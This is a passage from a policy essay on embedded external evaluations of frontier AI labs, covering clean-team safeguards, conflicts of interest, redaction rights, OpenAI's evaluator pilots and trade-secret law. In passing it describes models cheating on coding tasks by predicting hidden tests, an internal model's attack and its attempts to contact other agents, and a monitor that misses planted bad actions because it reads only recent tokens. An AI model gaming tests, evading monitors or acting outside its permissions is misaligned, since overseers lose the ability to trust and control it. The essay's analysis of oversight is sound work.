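| Outside lawyers vet the clean team | The developer approves each evaluator | Agreed in some of OpenAI's pilots |
| Members may not download data | Evaluators use the developer's machines on its premises | Agreed in some of OpenAI's pilots |
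| Lawyers monitor compliance | An employee watches the evaluators work | Tried at OpenAI; under wider discussion |
| A firewall separates people who deal with rivals | Nobody works inside two labs at once | Under discussion |
| People with competing roles may not join | Evaluators disclose conflicts of interest | In OpenAI's protocols |
| Lawyers may not do related patent work for a time | Evaluators observe a cooling-off period | In OpenAI's protocols |

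Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes the terms of one assessment in unusual detail. Transluce, a nonprofit that studies AI behaviour, agreed to spend six weeks at OpenAI from early December, reviewing the company's alignment tests. OpenAI must approve each team member and can screen them for security, confidentiality or conflict-of-interest problems. It provides devices, workspace and computing power but does not pay Transluce.

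Those three grounds for screening are reasonable, but outside lawyers do the vetting in a merger. Here, OpenAI is being assessed and also decides who may assess it, so it could cite a vague worry about confidentiality to exclude a critic. An independent lawyer could check candidates against the same three grounds and protect OpenAI's secrets equally well.

On-site machines are the least controversial precaution. They make it much harder to walk out with a dataset or a copy of a model, but they can't stop someone from remembering an idea. Evaluators lose little except convenience by using them. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, from the AI policy research organisation GovAI, argues that working inside a company allows deeper access under stronger security controls.

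Escorts can't stop auditors from carrying secrets to rivals either. When METR and Redwood Research each sent a researcher to test OpenAI's monitoring system from 21 July to 11 August, OpenAI staff accompanied both on site, CNA reports. An escort can stop a visitor from photographing a screen or entering the wrong room. But an escort who sits in on interviews also learns who criticised the company, and employees may say less as a result. A sensible compromise would be to escort evaluators around the building but let them interview employees in private.

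A clean team is meant to let a few trustworthy people see the sensitive material, but AI companies haven't fully granted that access. Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that assessors may speak only to pre-approved employees and can't read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) adds that terms differ between assessors.

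In a passage that thezvi quotes, OpenAI says it can go beyond test access and give assessors source code, training data and model checkpoints, depending on what each evaluation needs. But a company that vets assessors, supplies their machines and watches them work has much less reason to withhold relevant documents from them.

### Where AI audits differ from mergers

AI auditors usually have less incentive to misuse secrets than clean team members, who often work for the buyer that would profit from the data. Most auditors have no frontier model to improve, so the main dangers are that they accidentally give a rival a hint or later take a job with one.

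Some evaluators have other business interests. Goodfire, one of OpenAI's four assessors, will use its software platform to study OpenAI's training runs, and ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that Goodfire's findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers. If Goodfire learned how to diagnose a failing training run and built that knowledge into its platform, other developers using it could benefit. Transluce also offers a tool for analysing AI agents' behaviour, and Anthropic's evaluator, Faculty, is part of the consulting company Accenture. Each could put a firewall between staff who visit labs and those who build products or advise clients, although this is harder in an organisation with few experts.

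A lab could also buy an evaluator. According to thezvi, The Information reported that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, but Goodfire declined. If the evaluator had worked inside a competitor, its team would bring what it had learned to the buyer. A ban on working at two labs at once would not cover this, because the evaluators would be working at only one. Contracts should therefore state what happens after a sale. For instance, they could require the evaluator to hand back its notes and keep staff who had visited a competitor out of the buyer's training teams.

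#### Repeated visits

The FTC's advice to destroy documents and analysis makes sense for merger reviews because they end, but AI assessments may continue or be repeated. GovAI recommends continuous embedded assessments, with detailed public reports at least quarterly. Transluce expects to return to OpenAI in early 2027 for a more complete assessment. An evaluator who had destroyed everything after the first visit would have to start again and could not tell whether a problem had grown worse.

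A developer can largely prevent an evaluator's notes from reaching rivals by storing them on its own premises between visits. But the evaluator will still remember what they saw, and each visit refreshes that memory. The prices a clean team member remembers eventually go out of date, while an evaluator who visits a lab every quarter stays current on its methods.

#### Ideas that last

A better way to grade a model's work might be useful for years, while last year's price list soon loses its value. An auditor who learns the method also can't return or destroy that knowledge. Judges face the same problem with lawyers, who can't forget what they have learned, so they sometimes restrict how lawyers use it by barring them from patent work. An AI evaluator could similarly promise not to help a rival design training methods for a set period, while remaining free to test the rival's safeguards.

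Even so, auditing and advice overlap more than litigation and patent work. A lawyer can easily avoid writing a patent, but when an evaluator finds a fault, the developer will naturally ask how to fix it.

#### Few people and frequent moves

Large mergers can draw on thousands of lawyers, accountants and consultants, but few people can examine a frontier training run, and the labs want to hire them. The safety researchers Korbak and Balesni, for example, were at the UK's AI Security Institute and Apollo Research before they joined OpenAI. Such moves are not improper, and hiring evaluators may make a lab safer.

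Cooling-off periods are hard to enforce. A developer can get an evaluation organisation to promise not to send the same person to a rival for six months. But that person could resign and take a job with the rival, and California, where OpenAI and Anthropic are based, voids most contracts that would prevent it. Developers could agree not to hire one another's evaluators, but such agreements between competitors can break antitrust law. Trade-secret law would still forbid the new employee to use what they had learned, but the developer would have to prove that they had used it.

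As Casper and colleagues pointed out, developers already run this risk with their own staff. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six, which adds very few people to those who already know OpenAI's methods. If the company gives those six the same access as some of its researchers, there seems to be little reason for them to face much stricter limits on their next job than those researchers do.

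#### Comparisons between labs

An outsider who has seen only one company's safeguards can't easily judge whether they are unusually weak. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) was valuable partly because it covered four companies at once, and METR designed the exercise so that it could be repeated periodically.

The proposed ban on working at two labs at once would be tolerable for individuals but would do serious damage if it applied to whole organisations. METR already has six employees at Anthropic and plans two assessments at OpenAI, so it would have to give up its work with one of them. A developer might also end up with an evaluator that knew no other developer's practices, which would benefit developers whose own practices are weak.

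An evaluator can instead put a firewall between its own teams. One team works at lab A and another at lab B, and both complete the same form for a third group that visits neither. On the form, each team could report what share of agents the lab's monitors cover and how many planted bad actions those monitors catch. The third group would compare the answers without learning how either lab trains its models.

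Separate teams miss some of what a single evaluator would notice. If A uses a useful check that the team at B has never heard of, that team can't tell that B lacks it. To help with this, the team at A could turn what it noticed into a general question, such as whether monitors cover agents during training, and ask A's permission to add it to the form. Over several rounds, the form would come to cover much of what the best developers do. A might sometimes refuse, but it would have little reason to object to a question that revealed nothing about its solution.

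### One trick and two labs

Suppose an auditor spends three months at lab A, where models had been cheating on programming tasks by guessing what the hidden tests would check. Lab A found that having another model rewrite the tests before each attempt cut cheating from 8% of attempts to 1% and also made the models better programmers. The auditor then moves to lab B, where models cheat in 8% of attempts and the tests never change.

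| What the auditor could tell B | What B would learn about A |
|---|---|
| B's models cheat in 8% of attempts | Nothing |
| B's models cheat because they can predict the tests | Nothing directly, though it may be a hint |
| Another developer has reduced cheating to 1% | A solution exists, and B may guess who found it |
| B should rewrite the tests before each attempt | The whole trick |

She can make the first statement but not the last. The third is a useful comparison, but because there are so few frontier developers, she should make it only if A agrees or if the figure covers enough companies to conceal A's own number.

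The second is the hardest to judge. B's own records support it, and a good auditor who had never visited A might well have reached the same conclusion, though she might have spent a week on other explanations first. If the auditor who did visit A goes straight to the tests, B's engineers can infer that she has seen this problem before, even if she never mentions A. No lawyer reviewing her written report would catch that, because the hint is in her choice of questions.

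An auditor who has worked at company A and is about to audit its rival B could reduce the risk of carrying A's secrets there by having a colleague who has never been to A write the audit plan. If she follows the plan and records her reasons for any departure from it, A can later check whether her questions came from B's evidence. Sending the colleague instead would be safer still, provided the organisation has a second person who is good enough to do the audit.

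A cooling-off period would also help, but how long it should last depends on the secret. In the earlier case, a method is first used in month 0 and released in a model in month 8, and rivals work it out four months later. The auditor leaves A at the end of month 3.

| Cooling-off period | When she starts at B | Lead that A loses if she reveals the trick at once |
|---|---|---|
| None | Month 3 | 9 months |
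| Six months | Month 9 | 3 months |
| Nine months | Month 12 | None |

If A had released the model in month 0, one month would have been enough. The restriction should therefore end, like a publication delay, once A publishes the method or a similar one appears elsewhere. It should also have a maximum length so that A can't extend it forever.

Long waiting periods leave few experts available. Suppose an organisation has 12 qualified people, and each spends four months inside one lab and then waits nine months before entering another. On average, fewer than four of them would be inside a lab at any time. They could spend the nine months on public research. They could also return to the lab they had just left, but repeated visits to one company increase the risk of capture.

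Keeping A's secret also leaves B's models cheating. That may be acceptable if the result is some bad code, since B can look for its own fix once it knows how often its models cheat and why. If the cheating led B's agents to break into other companies' computers, the auditor should immediately report the danger to B and its regulator, using B's own records. If A refused to license its fix, the regulator could still make B stop the affected training until B finds its own.

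## Who decides what is withheld from an outside assessment

An evaluator may see a paragraph as evidence about a safeguard while the developer sees it as part of the training recipe, and both may be right. The developer grants the access and can insist on reading the report first, and so far it has usually decided whether such a paragraph appears in the public version. A person familiar with past dealings between evaluators and AI companies told Reuters that this overlap can lead to arguments and redactions.

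Developers have held two kinds of control over reports. A right of approval lets a developer block a report until the evaluator changes it, while a right of redaction only lets the developer remove particular confidential content. OpenAI had a right of approval over METR's June evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, which opens with a note that OpenAI's communications and legal team had required review and approval of the post (METR, 2026).

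### The September pledges and the evaluators' letter

On 12 September 2026, both companies seemed ready to give up much of this control. Anthropic's Dario Amodei called for the industry to pace AI development, starting with embedded evaluators who should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control". OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised evaluators "employee-like access" to internal systems. Days later, OpenAI said assessors should have "editorial independence", but that labs could still protect sensitive information.

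A company could keep these promises and still redact heavily. An evaluator could be free to conclude that the company's monitors are inadequate but unable to publish the evidence, which would make the conclusion much easier to dismiss. "Employee-like" is also vague, since a salesperson and a safety researcher at the same company see different things.

Evaluators tried to pin the promises down on 18 September in an open letter, the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). More than 100 people signed it at first, including the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton, and more than 200 had done so by October. The letter sets five conditions:

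- Evaluators keep full editorial control, and the companies they assess neither own them nor make payment depend on the findings.
- Each company embeds several organisations with different expertise, and they may say where they disagree.
- Evaluators disclose their methods, findings, access and terms, and can speak to the company's board without a filter.
- Companies don't retaliate against evaluators for unflattering conclusions, and funding continues after such conclusions.
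- Evaluators get the same access as senior employees who carry out comparable risk assessments, including private conversations with staff.

The letter accepts that companies need to redact some material, but would let them do so only to protect critical interests in intellectual property, customers' information, privacy, security and public safety, and only within a limited time. Limiting redaction to critical interests matters because almost everything an embedded evaluator reads is non-public. A company that may redact anything non-public can remove nearly all the evidence, but it would struggle to argue that every figure was critical to its business.

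At the end of September, the heads of six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which includes a promise to work with an independent external auditor or evaluator. The accord does not specify how the reviews should work. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) describes the result as a "lopsided power dynamic", since evaluators had no uniform rules to cite when a company refused a request.

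### The October negotiations

Reuters' account of the talks is less encouraging than the pledges. Two people familiar with the talks told Reuters that Anthropic and OpenAI were seeking strict editorial control over what evaluators could publish as recently as 5 October. By 8 October, Anthropic's position towards some evaluators appeared to have softened.

Both companies disputed parts of this account. Anthropic said the account did not accurately describe all its discussions, and that evaluators it had worked with before controlled their methods, criteria, conclusions and what they published. But it reserved the right to comment on and approve reports by new firms while those firms learned how its models operate. OpenAI said it was not seeking approval over the full text of reports. It said its standard practice was to redact confidential information, and that evaluators could disclose whether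 it had made major redactions.

Anthropic understandably treats new evaluators differently from old ones, because an inexperienced firm could reveal a secret without recognising it. A right to redact would deal with that danger. The right to approve a new evaluator's whole report also gives Anthropic a say over conclusions that contain no secrets, and new evaluators know the company least and may be least able to argue.

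It is unclear whether Faculty, Anthropic's first embedded evaluator, can publish a report that Anthropic dislikes. In September Anthropic said it was still working out what evaluators could access and how they would report their findings, and it does not appear to have published Faculty's final terms. The best-documented later arrangement is with METR, an evaluator Anthropic already knew. Even METR had to publish its report on the pace of Anthropic's research without most of its best evidence.

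The standard practice OpenAI described also had an exception. When METR and Redwood Research tested its monitoring system in July and August, OpenAI received a full 61-page report and the public received a broad summary. According to CNA, the two evaluators could not independently disclose OpenAI's redactions, although they could in some earlier work. Readers of the summary therefore could not tell whether the full report was short or had been heavily cut. The evaluators expected more transparency in future.

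### OpenAI's November pilots

On 16 November, OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* includes general protocols on access, disputes, conversations with employees, conflicts of interest and publication. Terms can vary considerably within the programme, as those described by Apollo and Transluce show.

| Term | Apollo Research | Transluce |
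|---|---|---|
| Access | Relevant code, datasets, reinforcement learning records and checkpoints, within agreed claims, models and periods | A handful of models with their raw chains of thought, selected alignment tests, many transcripts and safety case documents |
| Length | Four months | Six weeks |
| Approval of staff | OpenAI selects the employees Apollo may talk to; Apollo can suggest others | OpenAI approves each Transluce team member |
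| Redaction | OpenAI may ask Apollo to cut confidential information, including evidence, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable | OpenAI may ask Transluce to cut intellectual property and other non-public information |
| Comment on redactions | Apollo can explain how they affect its conclusions and readers' ability to assess them | Transluce can say if they meaningfully affected its conclusions |
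| Internal-only models | Access to selected unreleased models | Access to at least one, but no publication of results about it |
| What employees say | Apollo can publish it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently | Not among the terms Transluce lists |
| Disputes | OpenAI's general protocol | First OpenAI's contact person, then its executives and the Safety and Security Committee |
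| Reports | Two public reports, which will list questions Apollo could not assess | A public report; the committee also receives the unredacted findings |

The Safety and Security Committee belongs to the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that oversees the company.

METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date, including failures that the company's own tests and monitors may have missed. OpenAI chose the run, but thezvi quotes the company as saying that METR will set its own priorities within it and can sample checkpoints, training records and monitoring records. This gives METR considerable freedom to investigate anything odd. thezvi thinks Goodfire's assignment, whose findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers, looks a lot like contract work.

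Two of the terms in the table deserve more attention than the usual argument about redactions. The first bars Transluce from publishing results about internal-only models. The main model in the Hugging Face attack was an internal research model, so if Transluce found the same tendencies in its successor, the committee would learn of them but the public would not. OpenAI has a reason for the ban, since a detailed result might reveal an unannounced capability, but a finding such as "one internal model repeatedly tried to contact other agents" would reveal very little about how OpenAI trained it.

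The other is the rule on what employees say. It relies on attestation, a formal statement by the developer that something is true. Suppose an engineer tells Apollo that a monitor was off for a week during training. If Apollo finds the gap in the monitoring records, it can publish that finding, subject to redaction. Otherwise it has to ask OpenAI to confirm what the engineer said. If OpenAI refuses, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions, but readers will not learn that the monitor was off.

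There is a sensible case for such a rule, since engineers make mistakes and a published remark might be traced to one of a few people. But the rule gives OpenAI more power over oral evidence than over documents, and oral evidence often concerns things nobody wrote down.

OpenAI may also withhold information from Apollo itself for reasons of technical infeasibility, security or intellectual property, according to UA.News. OpenAI has agreed not to hide data merely because they are unfavourable. That promise is welcome but hard to enforce, because the same record can be both embarrassing and commercially valuable, and only OpenAI knows which reason led it to withhold the record.

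Transluce will publish what access it requested, which requests OpenAI approved or declined, and how those decisions affected its conclusions. If OpenAI declines every request about one subject, readers will see the pattern even though they cannot see the records.

### The dispute over "employee-like access"

Many safety researchers thought the pilots fell far short of Altman's promise. Sydney Von Arx, the founder of the research group Nightingale, told NPR that the assessors had very narrow scopes and that only two of the four seemed really able to talk to employees. If an employee not on the approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation, so an employee with a complaint about management would probably not get in touch.

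Von Arx says that interviews with employees show outsiders their own blind spots. OpenAI's Slack messages could do the same, but evaluators lacked access to them. An evaluator can request a document only after learning that it exists, and casual messages between engineers are a good way to learn that. The narrow scope of access therefore limits which questions evaluators think to ask as well as which ones they can answer.

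OpenAI answered that embedded evaluations have no standards yet, that it expects to deepen the relationships over time, and that what it learns will help establish good practice. It said assessors can ask to speak to people outside the approved list and seek formal statements about things they learn informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads this work at OpenAI, stressed that the company was giving deep access to some of its most sensitive tools and models.

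The pilots go well beyond testing a finished model through an interface, and a company could reasonably start with a limited trial. OpenAI's reply would be more convincing if the company had set a date for wider access or said which restrictions it meant to remove. thezvi notes that OpenAI connected the pilots to the White House Accord, which promises only an independent assessment, and didn't mention Altman's stronger pledge. He still welcomes the pilots as valuable and voluntary. Apollo Research considers its right to explain the conditions and limits of its work essential to the agreement.

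### Evaluators with something to lose

A right to object to redactions is of little use if the evaluator is afraid to exercise it. Rumman Chowdhury, a former US science envoy for AI, told Reuters that evaluators know their privileged access "comes at a cost". An organisation that hopes to be invited back may accept a doubtful redaction without outsiders knowing.

AEF-1, a standard from the AI Evaluator Forum, is meant to expose some of these pressures by having evaluators publish a checklist on their independence and the conditions of their work. The open letter cites it as an example of suitable terms, and Transluce will use it for its OpenAI report.

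Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, argues that the standard is full of loopholes. One of its questions is whether evaluation staff work for the assessed company or a direct competitor during the evaluation, so someone who left the company last month or has a job offer from it can truthfully answer "no". By comparison, the journal PNAS asks authors about competing interests from the previous 48 months.

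One evaluator on METR's assessment of Anthropic was discussing a job with the company, yet the checklist recorded "no". METR disclosed this conflict to its readers, and Bak-Coleman cites those disclosures, but the standard's question would not have revealed it. He also points out that Anthropic invested in Goodfire in 2025. If Anthropic still owns a stake, AEF-1 would require Goodfire to disclose it but would not stop Goodfire from assessing OpenAI.

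Asking about recent employment and pending offers would be an easy improvement. Dependence on future access is harder to fix, and Bak-Coleman argues that AEF-1 cannot address it. This dependence will probably last as long as the assessed company decides whether to invite an evaluator back.

### The dismissal of three OpenAI researchers

In October 2026 OpenAI dismissed three employees who worked on safety. One of them, Tomek Korbak, had been the company's technical contact for METR and Redwood Research during the Hugging Face investigation, so the dismissals raised the question of what a developer's staff may tell outside evaluators.

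The three said afterwards that they worried OpenAI was retreating from its promise of embedded evaluators. When OpenAI announced the pilots a month later, Korbak wrote that embedded auditing would work only if auditors got employee-level access instead of being hired for a specific job. He called Altman's promise an "awkward overpromise" that the company wanted to walk back quietly.

OpenAI's position is that contact with evaluators should go through agreed channels, with approved employees and formal statements. NPR's report on the pilots includes no reason from OpenAI for the dismissals. It has not been established whether the three were dismissed over something they told an evaluator, what that information was, or whether any of them broke a confidentiality rule. Telling an investigator that a set of transcripts was incomplete would be very different from passing on details of an unreleased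 architecture.

Whatever happened, other employees now have a reason to be careful. SB 53's whistleblower protections are of limited help to them because they cover reports to the authorities or within the company, but not to an outside evaluator. The open letter asks for evaluators to be protected from retaliation but does not mention the employees who talk to them. A developer and an evaluator could fill this gap by agreeing to treat a truthful answer to the evaluator's question as authorised, provided it stays within the agreed subject of the assessment.

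### When the law demands a secret

A legislature could take the decision away from developers by requiring them to publish certain facts. But in the United States, the Fifth Amendment bars the government from taking private property for public use without just compensation. Trade secrets count as property, and publication destroys them, so a company can argue that a disclosure law takes its property.

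xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, made this argument against California's AB 2013, which took effect on 1 January 2026. The law requires developers of generative AI to post a high-level summary of their training datasets. The summary must cover the sources or owners of the data, the number of data points (a general range is enough), any copyrighted or personal material, and how the developer cleaned the data. AB 2013 has no exemption for trade secrets, whereas SB 53 lets developers redact them.

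xAI sued in December 2025. It claimed that its choice of datasets and its methods of preparing them were valuable because competitors did not know them, and that the law would destroy this value without payment. It also claimed that the law was too vague and forced it to speak against its will. xAI asked for a preliminary injunction, which would have suspended enforcement against it during the case.

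In March 2026 Jesus Bernal, a federal district judge in California, refused xAI's request. He accepted that details of training data could in principle be trade secrets, but found that xAI had argued largely in general terms about why datasets matter. It had not shown that it used unusual datasets or cleaned them in an unusual way, or that a high-level summary would reveal any such secret, so it had not shown that it was likely to win.

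The ruling does not decide whether AB 2013 is constitutional. xAI could return with more specific evidence, filed under seal to protect its secrets. The company has appealed to the Ninth Circuit, which does not appear to have ruled yet. For now, the case mainly shows that a company cannot block a disclosure law just by claiming that the whole subject is secret.

#### Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto

The leading decision on whether a regulator may disclose or use data that a company gave it is *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984). Monsanto had given the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) studies of the health, safety and environmental effects of its pesticides, and objected when the law allowed the agency to disclose them and use them to assess competitors' products. The Supreme Court considered the character of the government's action, its economic effect, and whether it interfered with reasonable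 expectations on which the company had based its investment. The Court decided the case on the last factor, which depended on when Monsanto had submitted the data.

| Date of submission | What the law said at the time | Could disclosure be a taking? |
|---|---|---|
| Before 22 October 1972 | It did not promise secrecy | No |
| 22 October 1972 to 30 September 1978 | It promised secrecy for data that the company marked as trade secrets | Yes |
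| From 1 October 1978 | It warned companies that the EPA could use and disclose such data | No |

A company that submitted data after the warning had chosen to accept disclosure in return for permission to sell a pesticide. The Court also held that a company generally cannot get an injunction against a taking if it can sue for compensation afterwards.

The 1978 law let the EPA disclose studies of a pesticide's safety but generally protected information about how a company manufactured the product. This distinction is very similar to the one between safety information and training recipes. An AI law that did the same, and gave developers notice before they submitted their reports, would have a fairly strong precedent.

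#### Philip Morris v. Reilly

Massachusetts went further with a 1996 law that required tobacco companies to list each brand's ingredients in order of quantity, and allowed the state to publish the lists if doing so could reduce risks to health. In *Philip Morris v. Reilly* (2002), the federal appeals court for the First Circuit ruled that this was an unconstitutional taking, although the judges in the majority differed in their reasons.

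The companies had spent heavily on keeping their blends secret, and publication would have let competitors copy them. The lead opinion also doubted that the lists would do much for public health. It distinguished Monsanto's case because the companies had received nothing special in exchange, and the state could not demand their secrets just for letting them sell a lawful product in Massachusetts.

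California developers could use this argument, since AB 2013 does not offer them a licence in return for their summaries. In *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015), the Supreme Court likewise refused to treat the right to sell raisins as a special government benefit. California can reply that frontier AI is more like pesticides than raisins, that a high-level summary reveals much less than a list of ingredients, and that developers have known about AB 2013 since 2024. The First Circuit's decision also does not bind courts in California.

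The two cases suggest that a legislature has the most freedom when it asks for safety results, gives notice and avoids promising secrecy that it may later withdraw, and the least when it publishes a complete recipe and the benefit is doubtful. Requiring a company to show the recipe to an official in confidence should be much safer legally than either kind of publication, because the company can still keep the secret from its rivals. Giving a regulator an unredacted copy therefore has legal as well as practical advantages.

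### Remedies for a disputed redaction

The easiest remedy is to give a reason for each redaction. "Intellectual property" is too broad, since it could justify withholding either an optimiser setting or an embarrassing test result. The reason should specify the kind of content removed and the harm that publishing it would cause. Commercial reasons should also have an end date, because most training methods lose their value as rivals catch up.

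In a hypothetical test, an evaluator plants 80 bad actions, and a monitor misses 12 of them because it reads only the last 2,000 tokens of each record.

| Version | What readers see |
|---|---|
| Blanket redaction | "Results of the monitor test removed: intellectual property." |
| Narrow redaction | "The monitor missed 12 of 80 planted actions. Cause removed: it would help an agent avoid the monitor. To be published after repair." |

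Readers of the narrow version learn that the monitor missed 15% of the actions and lose only what an attacker could use, so the developer would have no honest reason to prefer the blanket version.

The evaluator should also explain how each redaction affects the conclusions. Apollo and Transluce have both secured some version of this right, and exercising it reveals none of the developer's secrets. The explanation would be more informative if the evaluator stated whether readers can reach the conclusion from the published evidence, can reach it only in part, or have to trust the evaluator completely. For METR's main conclusion about Anthropic's pace of research, readers would have to trust METR almost completely.

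A note can't restore missing evidence, and an evaluator that depends on the developer may understate the damage. A third party should therefore be able to read both versions and overrule the developer. Neither side should choose this reviewer alone. A retired judge or experienced lawyer could do this with a technical adviser, working to a short deadline and under the same confidentiality rules as the evaluator.

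The reviewer would need a test, and US criminal courts have a useful one for classified evidence. Under the Classified Information Procedures Act of 1980, a judge can let prosecutors replace a classified document with a summary if the defendant can make substantially the same defence with it. A reviewer of AI reports could ask whether a range, a rounded figure or a general description would let readers reach substantially the same judgement about risk. If so, the developer could use the substitute; otherwise, the reviewer would weigh the safety value of the original against the help it would give a rival or attacker.

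Reviewers will sometimes be wrong, and a published secret cannot be withdrawn, so a disputed passage should stay out of the report during a quick appeal while the rest is published on time. For recipes that would make a dangerous model much cheaper to build, the reviewer should probably have no power to order publication, only to require an honest description of what is missing.

An unredacted copy protects against a different failure, in which nobody with authority learns what the evaluator found. Transluce's copy goes to OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, a clear improvement on the 61-page report that went only to the company. A board committee can act quickly and has little reason to leak. But it is also part of the organisation under assessment, so it cannot tell the public that the company removed too much without criticising its own organisation.

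A regulator is more independent, but developers will be warier of it. ITPro reports that California sued OpenAI in the week the company announced its pilots, and that the state's attorney general said the Hugging Face attack was one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control". A company facing such a case will expect a candid report to become evidence, and may narrow what evaluators can examine. The law should therefore make the assessment compulsory and set its minimum scope, so that a company cannot avoid an awkward report by refusing access.

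No US law yet sets minimum terms for access and redaction in embedded evaluations. In Europe, the AI Office can already demand documents and appoint experts, and the European Commission's *Call for participants* invites specialists to advise it on embedded evaluations of the riskiest models. If the AI Office wrote minimum terms, evaluators could cite them when a developer refused access or redacted too much, and developers could no longer use the lack of standards as a reason for offering less.
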